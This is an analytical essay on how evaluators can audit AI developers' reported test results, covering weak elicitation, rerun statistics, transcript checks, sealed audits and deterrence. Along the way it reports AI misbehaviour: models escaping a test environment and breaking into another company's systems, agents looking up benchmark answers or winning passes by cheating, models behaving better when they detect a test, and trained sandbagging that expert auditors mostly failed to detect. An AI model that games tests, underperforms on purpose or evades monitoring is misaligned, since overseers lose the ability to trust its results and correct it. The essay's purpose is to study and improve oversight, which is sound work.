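A single threshold of five points for every test would work badly here. The evaluator would ignore the four-point error that removes a safeguard, but would act if the second-row model's true score turned out to be 26%, even though that difference changes nothing. Lowering the threshold to two points for every test would catch the four-point error, but it would also cause many disputes over differences that chance often produces.

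The distance is a starting point for setting the threshold, which should also depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. For a danger result, the evaluator should set the threshold well below the distance, for the same reason that auditors use a tolerable misstatement. For a coding result, the evaluator might tolerate even an error that moves the model ahead of a rival, because the audit may cost more than correcting a few purchases is worth. If the evaluator publishes its thresholds, a developer could misreport by slightly less than the threshold.

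Some models' true scores are too close to the trigger for a single run to show reliably which side they are on. If each item on a 500-item test is an independent draw, a model with a true score of 52% will score below 50% about 17% of the time by chance. When a result is this close to the trigger, it makes more sense for the developer to apply the safeguard than for the evaluator to dispute a two-point difference.

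A bigger obstacle is that developers often don't say where their decision points are. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025. OpenAI had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities partly because its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too high. An evaluator can't measure how close a result is to an unstated decision point. Asking developers to state it before they run the test would take almost no effort.

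### Whether anyone else will check

An audit wastes an evaluator's money if it catches an error that others would have exposed anyway. If free checks by outsiders prevent a share s of the harm, the remaining harm is p × C × (1 − s). Suppose outsiders prevent 80% of the harm from the inflated coding score and none from the understated danger score. The harm from the coding score falls from $100,000 to $20,000, while the harm from the danger score stays at $1 million.

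Outsiders do a lot of free checking of released models on public tests, because anyone with an account can run the tests. But these checks usually come weeks to months after a release, when early buyers have already chosen a model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities get much less outside checking, partly because public versions of the models often refuse them. Some of the tests are also internal to the developer, and some of the models are never released. Charnock, Williams and colleagues observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use the models internally.

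In March 2026, METR got inside access to test part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Members of the public could hardly have found these by using Claude.

Even invited outsiders may not see everything. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved. California law requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require them to publish the summaries, so free checkers may never see them.

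### Weak elicitation and missing tests

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools and prompts that keep it from stopping early. With weak elicitation, a developer can report an accurate score and still give a false impression of safety. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A low score therefore becomes a misreport when the developer presents it as the most the model can do.

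Reported scores can be far below what a model can achieve. AI Lab Watch describes a set of Meta's cyber tests on which the model's performance rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its argument was wrong. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

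Anthropic's results on part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research skills, show that weak elicitation can lower a score by more than a new model raises it. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6, which is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model and ten times the 0.03 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's weren't directly comparable, so elicitation may not explain all of the difference. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR that found the same pattern on certain agentic tasks.

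AI Lab Watch admits that it cherry-picked its examples, because outsiders can't see enough to do a systematic survey. The models are also more than a year old. These cases show that a danger score can be far too low, but they don't show how often that happens.

They also weaken the distance rule. If better tools would add 40 points, a model that scores 20% could cross a 50% trigger. Before relying on the distance, an evaluator needs some evidence that the developer tried hard to get a high score.

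Extra attempts can make a product look better, but allowing only one attempt on a danger test can make a dangerous model look harmless, because an attacker can try again. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably improve such a model easily. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic later allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that early warning depends on the best an agent can do with enough resources, which average benchmark scores don't measure.

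Missing tests are harder to spot than weak ones. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro for help with biological threats, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic gave no scores for Claude Opus 4's attacks on three simulated networks. It said only that the model generally did better than a predecessor that had passed two of the three.

Sometimes no adequate test exists. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. Developers can't fairly be blamed for not running a test that doesn't exist, but they can be blamed for writing conclusions as if they had run one.

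### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring at or near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in the employee survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

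Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also prepared an updated review that assumed Anthropic would correct this.

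METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. Public use provided a useful check on the risk claim without extra auditing, but only after the release that the claim was supposed to justify.

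METR grades its objections by their effect on the developer's key conclusion, much like a materiality scale. A "critical" issue is likely to change the conclusion, while a "significant" one adds meaningful uncertainty without changing it. METR graded the miscounted answer as significant. The miscount probably did little harm, since the conclusion seems to have been right. The wording of the survey is more worrying, because respondents could give the same reassuring answers about a model with a 40% chance of meeting the threshold.

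### Alignment assessments

An alignment assessment tests whether a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging work. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible" in its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the conclusion but disputed the strength of the case for it.

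METR's main objection was that the assessment might not be sensitive enough. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Anthropic hadn't said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so this assessment had no decision point either.

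Part of the difficulty is evaluation awareness, when a model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the assessment and still cause trouble in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Awareness doesn't always spoil a test, though. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the tasks are the same in testing and in real use, the model should be about equally suspicious in both.

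A model's alignment may also depend on the software around it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) studied 180 transcripts and found that a scaffold meant to help users verify answers raised one model's score for such help to the top of their scale but left another's unchanged. A developer that tests only the model therefore has limited grounds for claims about the products that others build with it.

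In 2025, Anthropic largely agreed with reviewers who made similar criticisms of an earlier pilot report, though it didn't endorse every concern and thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements. During the 2026 review, it answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some answers led METR to drop or downgrade its objections.

Anthropic also disclosed an error that had probably overstated a model's dangerous capabilities. It told METR privately that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to complete such tasks unnoticed, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

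Some critics think overstated danger is the more common problem. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Google DeepMind's Séb Krier, who wrote that most papers on scheming (a model secretly working against its developers or users) "skip basic scientific rigor" and interpret cherry-picked results. Overstating danger can cause needless delays and bad policy. But developers seldom have much to gain from it, and outside researchers can usually challenge a published claim of danger more easily than an unpublished test.

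### A ranking, and the case for reversing it

The table below ranks the forms of misreport by the harm they are likely to do after the free checks have been done. The ranking is based on judgement, not measurement.

| Rank | Misreport | Decision at stake | Free checking by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety conclusion stronger than its evidence | Whether to release a model or use it internally | Almost none before release |
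| 2 | Weak elicitation on a danger test | Whether to add safeguards | Little, since public versions often refuse |
| 3 | Omitted danger tests | Whether to add safeguards | Some, if outsiders have a similar test and enough access |
| 4 | False record, or the lowest of several runs, on an internal danger test | Whether to add safeguards | None without the developer's records |
| 5 | Passes won by cheating | How far to trust the model with long tasks | Some, from evaluators who read transcripts of their own runs |
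| 6 | Items seen in training | Purchases | Reruns repeat the error, but new tests can expose it |
| 7 | Omitted capability tests | Purchases | Good for public tests |
| 8 | Substituted model | Purchases | Good once the real model is available |
| 9 | Best of many, favourable settings or a false record on a public capability test | Purchases | The most of any form |

Weak elicitation is more harmful than reporting the lowest of several runs because it can understate a model's score by tens of points, while scores usually vary by only a few points between runs. A false record could understate the score by any amount, but it requires an outright lie, and there is no known case.

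One argument for the opposite ranking is that inflated scores can affect more people. If 100,000 companies read the inflated coding score instead of 1,000, the harm in the example rises to $10 million, ten times the figure for the missing safeguard. Inflated scores also misdirect researchers, investors and officials. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of Google's PaLM, whose press release would have led readers who trusted it to the wrong conclusion. People later came to regard PaLM as worse for most uses than the earlier GPT-3.5.

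The other argument for reversal is that danger scores may not affect decisions at all. AI Lab Watch found that OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on several biology tests, and that OpenAI still judged it below the high-risk threshold without explaining why. If a company would reach the same verdict whether the score was 48% or 52%, then p is close to zero and the misreport does almost no harm. This is a good reason to rank unsupported conclusions as more harmful than understated scores, because the company acts on the conclusion.

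The argument from numbers is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Even so, the inflated score remains the worse misreport only if outsiders prevent less than 90% of the $10 million in harm. Outsiders who rerun a famous public test might well prevent more than that, and customers who choose badly can switch to another model. But if outsiders stopped rerunning public tests, or developers based their sales claims on private tests instead, inflated capability scores should rank much higher in the table.

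## What an audit can detect and what it costs

Some of the most harmful misreports are hard for any audit to expose. An evaluator's chance of detecting a misreport depends on what it checks, how many items it can check, and what the developer lets it see. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### The size of a rerun

In the running example, a developer reports 80% and the true score is 75%. Suppose an evaluator reruns the test on fresh items (comparable problems the model hasn't seen). The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of flagging an honest report and wants an 80% chance of catching the five-point overstatement. That chance is the detection probability, d, for this misreport, which statisticians call statistical power.

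If the evaluator treats the reported 80% as exact, the number of items it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 420.

The square roots are the standard deviations of the result on a single item, the first if the report is true and the second if the true score is 75%. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances from the mean, in standard deviations, that leave 5% and 20% of a normal distribution in one tail. With 420 items, the evaluator flags the report if the model solves 322 or fewer.

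| True score behind a reported 80% | Fresh items needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 110 |
| 75% | 420 |
| 78% | 2,500 |
| 79% | 10,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items. Detecting that a reported danger score of 48% is really 52% would take about 960 items, which is more than many tests contain. To detect the five-point gap while accusing only 1% of honest developers, an evaluator needs about 670 items instead of 420.

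These figures make detection look easier than it is, because a reported score is rarely exact. If the 80% came from one run on 500 items, chance could have moved it by a couple of points. To show that chance in the two runs doesn't explain the gap, the evaluator would need about 3,100 fresh items.

Using the developer's own 500 items is much cheaper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the noise in a score into two parts. One comes from which questions the test happens to contain, and the other from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions:

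Var(score) = (variance between questions + average variance of answers) ÷ n.

If both runs use the same questions, the first part affects both scores equally and cancels out. In the earlier example, the model always solves 60% of the items, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the rest. The difference between two honest runs then has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, and a 500-item rerun catches a five-point gap about 89% of the time. But a rerun on the same items can't detect memorisation.

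Asking each question several times reduces the second kind of noise. Miller works through a comparison of two models on 198 questions, the same number as in GPQA Diamond. The smallest difference that the test detects 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Further repeats help less and less, because the differences between questions remain.

Similar test items provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. For example, a reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, and an evaluator needs nine times as many items to offset that increase. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical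 evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Testing more items doesn't help if the evaluator's set-up differs from the developer's. Suppose a developer honestly reports that its model scores 80% with its own scaffold, but the model scores 77% with the evaluator's. The 420-item rerun would then flag the honest report about 46% of the time, and a larger rerun would flag it more often. An evaluator therefore needs the developer's exact settings before it can treat a gap as evidence of misreporting.

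A rerun also needs the same model that the developer tested. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some companies hosting AI models replace a model without notice and keep the same name. A rerun a month after the launch may therefore test a different model.

### What a records check adds

A records check can need far fewer items. Suppose 25 of the developer's 400 claimed passes are false because the model cheated on them. If the evaluator picks passes at random and reads their transcripts, the chance that n picks are all genuine is at most (375 ÷ 400)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 47, so reading 47 transcripts exposes at least one false pass with 95% probability. (If the evaluator never picks the same pass twice, 44 are enough.)

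The records check needs fewer items because it only has to show that the score contains an error, and one false pass proves that. The size of the error remains uncertain. If the evaluator finds three false passes among 47, the total among the 400 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 70, which would put the corrected score between 66% and 79%. The evaluator would have to read many more transcripts to narrow that range.

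Rarer faults are also harder to find. If only five of the 400 passes are false, a reader needs to read about 180 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. All of these numbers are for a reader who recognises every false pass they see. A reader who misses half of them needs about 95 transcripts instead of 47 in the original example.

AI models can do some of the log reading. Kapoor and colleagues used one to help inspect the logs of agents on four benchmarks, and found two problems that the scores alone hadn't revealed. Agents were looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. An existing scaffold that the researchers had used for a customer-service benchmark also leaked test data, which invalidated results they had already paid for.

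Developers could make such checks cheaper by publishing their transcripts. Epoch AI publishes transcripts of its own GPQA Diamond runs, showing how it scored each answer, and uses a CAPTCHA to keep bots from copying the questions into training data. It publishes FrontierMath transcripts for only ten public questions because the others are secret.

Neither a rerun nor a check of the published run exposes a developer that ran the test honestly many times and reported the best result. The transcripts of the published run contain 400 genuine passes. A large enough rerun would show that 80% was too high, but a developer that ran the test once and got lucky would look the same. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs the full list of runs, including the discarded ones, and some reason to believe the list is complete, such as computing bills that match it.

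| Form of misreport | Rerun | Records check |
|---|---|---|
| False record | Exposes a large enough gap | Finds no run that matches the report |
| Substituted model | Exposes it if the public model scores lower | Exposes it if the logs identify the model |
| Best of many | Shows a high score but not the reason | Needs the full list of runs |
| Favourable settings | Exposes them if the evaluator uses the expected settings | Exposes them |
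| Omitted tests | Works only if the evaluator runs those tests itself | Needs the full list of runs |
| Items seen in training | Needs fresh items | Needs the training data |
| Passes won by cheating | Works only if someone reads the new transcripts | Exposes them if the reader recognises cheating |

### Eight reruns by Epoch AI

Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond shows how much a real set of reruns can detect. It found no significant gap for any of the eight developers. For each developer, Epoch AI used the best-performing model it had tested itself among those released between 2023 and 2025.

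| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

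The largest gaps, for Maverick and Mistral Large, are one standard error. The test required a gap of about two standard errors to flag inflation, so it had little power to detect moderate inflation.

Pooling the eight models helps somewhat. Six of the eight gaps are positive, and the average gap is about 0.7 points. But eight fair coin flips give six or more heads about 14% of the time, so the signs alone are weak evidence. If the eight errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 1 point, and the data would be consistent with an average inflation between −1.2 and 2.5 points.

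However, those standard errors are probably too large for this comparison. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. Even if a model had only a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, variation in its answers would contribute a standard error of only 0.9 points to that average. Most of the 2 to 3.2 points must therefore come from the choice of questions, at least for the models that got 16 runs. This fits the method that Epoch AI cites from a 2024 paper, apparently Miller's. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores and cannot explain a gap between them.

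Removing that shared noise makes the test more sensitive, but the result still depends on how many runs each developer averaged. If Epoch AI ran Maverick 16 times and calculated the error using Miller's method, Maverick's score varies by about 1.9 points from one run to the next. In that case, if Meta reported a single run, the 2.8-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck. If Meta averaged 16 runs, the gap is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be luck.

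Even then, inflation would not be the only possible explanation. By the same arithmetic, Mistral Large's gap of −2.7 points would be about three standard errors in the other direction, which inflation can't explain. Differences in prompts and settings could account for both gaps, and may also explain an older and much larger one. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

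The eight reruns are good evidence against widespread inflation of five points or more on this test, but they can't rule out inflation of one or two points. Resolving whether there is such inflation wouldn't require more reruns if the developers said how many runs they averaged and which settings they used.

### Failures too rare to see

Developers sometimes report that a model rarely or never does something. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a hacking test. A zero like this is stronger evidence when the test included more trials.

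If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This equals 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so after n trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. For 100 trials, that limit is 3%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

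The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. If an AI judge misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit. The preprint concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Wang proves that if a model's error rate is ε and the evaluator has m labelled examples, no method can detect miscalibration of about size ε unless m × ε is at least around 1. With an error rate of 1%, the evaluator needs at least roughly 100 examples.

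This threshold is closely related to the 3 ÷ n rule. When m × ε is 1, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and it can't learn much about errors from a sample that contains none.

Measuring the miscalibration takes far more data than detecting it. In Wang's analysis, the smallest achievable estimation error is proportional to (L × ε ÷ m)^⅓, where ε is the error rate, m is the number of examples, and L limits how sharply the miscalibration can change as the stated confidence changes. With L = 1 and a 1% error rate, estimating the miscalibration to within about 1 percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 examples. If the evaluator can choose which confidence levels to test, around 100 are enough. Both figures leave out constant factors.

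The theorem assumes that the mismatch changes smoothly, and it applies directly only to claims about confidence. Wang calculates that on a test of 14,042 questions, an evaluator can resolve accuracy differences as small as about 0.6 points, but calibration differences only if they are at least 2.8 points. Wang also compares typical claimed improvements on well-known benchmarks with the calibration limit and calls most of them unverifiable. That seems too harsh for improvements in accuracy, where the much lower accuracy limit applies.

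Wang also shows that an evaluator can't save money by doing without an answer key when it measures calibration. Without the key, it can't measure calibration reliably, however many times it queries the model or asks a second AI to judge it. Two models with very different calibration can give the same answers with the same stated confidence, and the evaluator needs the key to tell them apart.

### An audit that the model cannot recognise

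More trials help little if the model behaves better when it detects a test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a sealed audit that draws its sample from real use. Before the requests arrive, the auditor randomly chooses which ones to examine, for example the 17th and the 52nd, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to that list. The commitment hides the list for now and prevents the auditor from changing it later.

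The system handles all its requests as usual. An independent judge then assesses the chosen requests, and the auditor opens the envelope to prove that it chose them before seeing the results. Since every audited request is real, there are no test requests for the model to recognise.

deVadoss calculates how much this could matter. Suppose a system fails on 6% of real requests, and an auditor will certify it only if 400 samples show with high confidence that the rate is below 5%. That allows at most 11 failures. If the system recognises every test and fails 60% less often on tests, its apparent failure rate is 2.4%, and it wrongly gets the certificate 74% of the time. If it recognises half the tests, it gets the certificate about 9% of the time. Under a sealed audit, the figure is 0.2%.

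deVadoss did these calculations with invented systems and didn't test any language model. The method's conditions are also hard to meet. Someone the developer doesn't control has to be able to judge afterwards whether a request went wrong, without the system noticing. The auditor also needs access to real users' requests, which raises privacy problems.

A sealed audit is better at detecting everyday failures than dangerous capabilities. Very few users ask for help with a biological weapon, so a random sample of 400 requests will almost certainly contain none. The audit also can't start until somebody is using the system, so it can inform the decision to release the system only if the developer runs it during internal use.

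A good average can also hide a bad result for a small group. In deVadoss's example, the system fails on 15% of requests from a group that accounts for 1% of use, and on 2% of all other requests, so the overall failure rate is only 2.13%. An audit of 400 requests certifies the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 requests certifies it almost every time, because the larger sample measures the misleading average more precisely.

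To certify the small group separately, the auditor needs to judge 312 of the group's requests. With ordinary random sampling, it would have to judge 31,200 requests in total. An auditor that can identify the group's requests in advance could judge only those 312, but it would still have to wait for about 31,200 requests to arrive.

A company can also behave well on the items the auditor checked and change its behaviour elsewhere. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate the worst case in *Fairness Auditing*. Suppose a company decides on 500 applicants from each of two groups and approves half of each. The auditor examines 200 decisions, chosen as well as possible, and the company must keep those unchanged. The company can still create a gap of 60 percentage points between the groups' approval rates by altering the other decisions.

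This worst case assumes the company can alter each decision individually, which is much harder with a general-purpose model than with a list of applicants. But it shows why a one-time audit of a fixed sample is weak evidence about later behaviour. Sealed samples drawn repeatedly from real use would make the audit harder to game, because the company wouldn't know which decisions to leave unchanged.

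### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. The study came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, training two of them to hide abilities on certain tests, and the other team had to identify those two.

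After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three honest ones as sandbagging. The organisers then gave the team another 80 hours and let it train the models further, after which it got two right. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

Further training was better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training a model on one correct solution from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This may be acceptable in a test for dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. It's a bigger problem if the evaluator wants to penalise the developer.

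The study covers at most ten models, all based on a single Llama model, and one team of investigators, so Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate. They also trained the models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to an accident. Models that sandbag for other reasons could be easier or harder to catch. Still, experts with full access got three of five verdicts wrong after 240 hours of work, so an evaluator with only a public interface shouldn't assume it is likely to catch this kind of misreport.

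### What the checks cost

Computing costs for ordinary agentic tests are modest. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That is $1.84 per attempt, so a 420-item rerun at the same average price would cost about $770. The cost per attempt varied widely, because the most expensive model in the study cost at least 150 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as the cheapest.

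Harder tasks and longer runs quickly raise the cost of an audit. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model gets one attempt at each problem, and the attempt ends if it uses up $300 or 72 hours of working time. If every attempt used the full $300, a 420-item rerun would cost $126,000, assuming that many suitable problems existed.

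| Work | Published cost |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one pass | Several hundred dollars |
| Eight agent benchmarks, one agent (median) | About $800 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, one pass with the costliest model | Over $2,200 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one run of GPT-6 Astra | About $20,000 |
| All attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the same 68 problems | Over $220,000 |
| Setting up one agent benchmark without shared software | Up to a week of one person's time |
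| Looking for sandbagging in five models | 240 hours of work |

The SWE-bench figures come from *EarlyEval* (2026), and the median for eight benchmarks comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Both are about ways to make testing cheaper. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting an agent's success or failure before its run ends, and reports that this largely preserves agents' scores and rankings. An evaluator could use such a method to decide which results to check, but a developer accused of misreporting could reasonably object if the evidence were a predicted failure.

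Budgeting for a rerun is harder than the table suggests. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that published or sampled costs may not match the cost of running an agent on a full benchmark. Repeated runs also multiply the cost. Epoch AI says that testers usually run benchmarks like GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times, but to save money it did only four runs per provider when it compared hosting companies.

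The Erdős runs also show that a single attempt can miss problems a model is able to solve. In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. In further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, it solved three more, two of them in only one of three tries. An outsider who repeated the official run and got one or three solutions instead of two would have no grounds to suspect misreporting.

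Successes on this test are much cheaper to verify than failures. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so anyone with the proof can confirm a success without running the model again. But the only direct way to check a reported failure is to give the model another attempt, which may cost another $300. Reassuring results from tests of dangerous capabilities are usually reports of failure, so they tend to be more expensive to check.

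Delay can also make a rerun less informative. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026. Models trained after that date may have the answers in their training data, so evaluators will have to drop or replace those problems.

Staff time often costs more than computing. Setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut this to hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, a week of work costs $4,000, five times the median bill for running an agent on eight benchmarks. At the same rate, the search for sandbagging cost $24,000 for five models, or $4,800 each.

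The cost of access is harder to estimate, because the developer decides whether to grant it. An evaluator may have to negotiate a contract, travel to the developer's offices, and accept limits on what it can publish. It may also risk leaking its test questions. Epoch AI notes that developers' own interfaces to their open models often have weaker data security than other companies' interfaces, so evaluators with private questions may prefer to avoid them. They can use a third-party host instead, but it may serve the model badly.

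### Proving that a test took place as described

Cryptography and special hardware could let a developer prove some facts about a run without handing over the model. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Practically any change to the file produces a different string. If the developer publishes the hash of a log as soon as the run ends, an evaluator who later receives the log can tell whether anyone has edited it since, but not whether it was genuine to begin with.

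Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area where even the machine's owner can't easily interfere with it, then sign a statement identifying the program and the files it used. For a test run, the statement could tie the 80% to a particular model, scaffold and set of items. The evaluator would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody had found a way around the protection.

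A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting a manufacturer. It is a mathematical proof that a certain computation gave a certain result, and it can keep the inputs secret. In principle, a developer could prove that the model with a published hash gave the recorded answers, without revealing the model. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so for now it is poorly suited to long tests of very large models.

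Either method could expose a false record, and also a substituted model if customers could verify the hash of the model they were using. The savings would be small for a public test that costs $770 to rerun, larger for a $20,000 run, and largest for tests that outsiders can't rerun at any price, such as a danger test on a version of the model without safeguards.

Proof that one run took place doesn't show whether the developer did other runs on other machines, so the developer can still publish the best of many. To prevent this, the evaluator can wait until the developer has committed to a model and its settings, then supply fresh items or the random numbers that the run will use. Because only that run counts, the developer can't pick its luckiest result, however often it rehearses.

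A signed record still can't show that the test items were absent from the training data, unless the developer also proves what it trained on. If the model passed by cheating, the record would show a pass. It also can't show that the developer tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability, or that a low score justifies the safety conclusion in the system card. Weak elicitation and overconfident safety conclusions are probably the most harmful misreports, and detecting them requires an expert with enough access and time to examine how the developer designed the test.

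## How much auditing deters misreporting

An audit that finds nothing can still be worth its cost, because a developer that expects an audit has less reason to misreport. How often the evaluator must audit to deter misreporting depends on what the developer could gain from it, what it would lose if caught, and how good the audits are. The dollar figures below are illustrative, apart from the statutory fines.

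### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer cares only about expected money. If it misreports, it has a q × d chance of being caught, in which case it loses the gain and pays the penalty F. Otherwise it keeps the gain G. Its expected profit from misreporting is

(1 − qd) × G − qd × F.

An honest report earns nothing extra, so misreporting doesn't pay if

q × d ≥ G ÷ (G + F).

With a gain of $2 million and a penalty of $3 million, the right-hand side is 0.4. If audits expose 80% of the misreports they examine, the evaluator must audit half of all reports. Raising the penalty to $18 million lowers the right-hand side to 0.1, so auditing one report in eight is enough.

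| Chance that an audit exposes a misreport (d) | F = $3m | F = $18m | F = $98m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | No rate deters | 100% | 20% |

The table gives the audit rate needed when the gain is $2 million. If d is below G ÷ (G + F), even auditing every report won't deter the developer. With d at 10% and a penalty of $3 million, a developer that expects an audit every time still makes $1.5 million on average by misreporting. Experts who searched for sandbagging models did poorly even with full access, so detection may be this weak for some forms of misreporting. More audits of the same quality would then waste money, and the evaluator would need better audits or a larger penalty.

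This reasoning goes back to Becker (1968), who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Becker showed that if offenders care only about expected money, an authority can save on policing by catching very few of them and punishing those few severely. In the example, a penalty of $198 million would let the evaluator audit only one report in 80.

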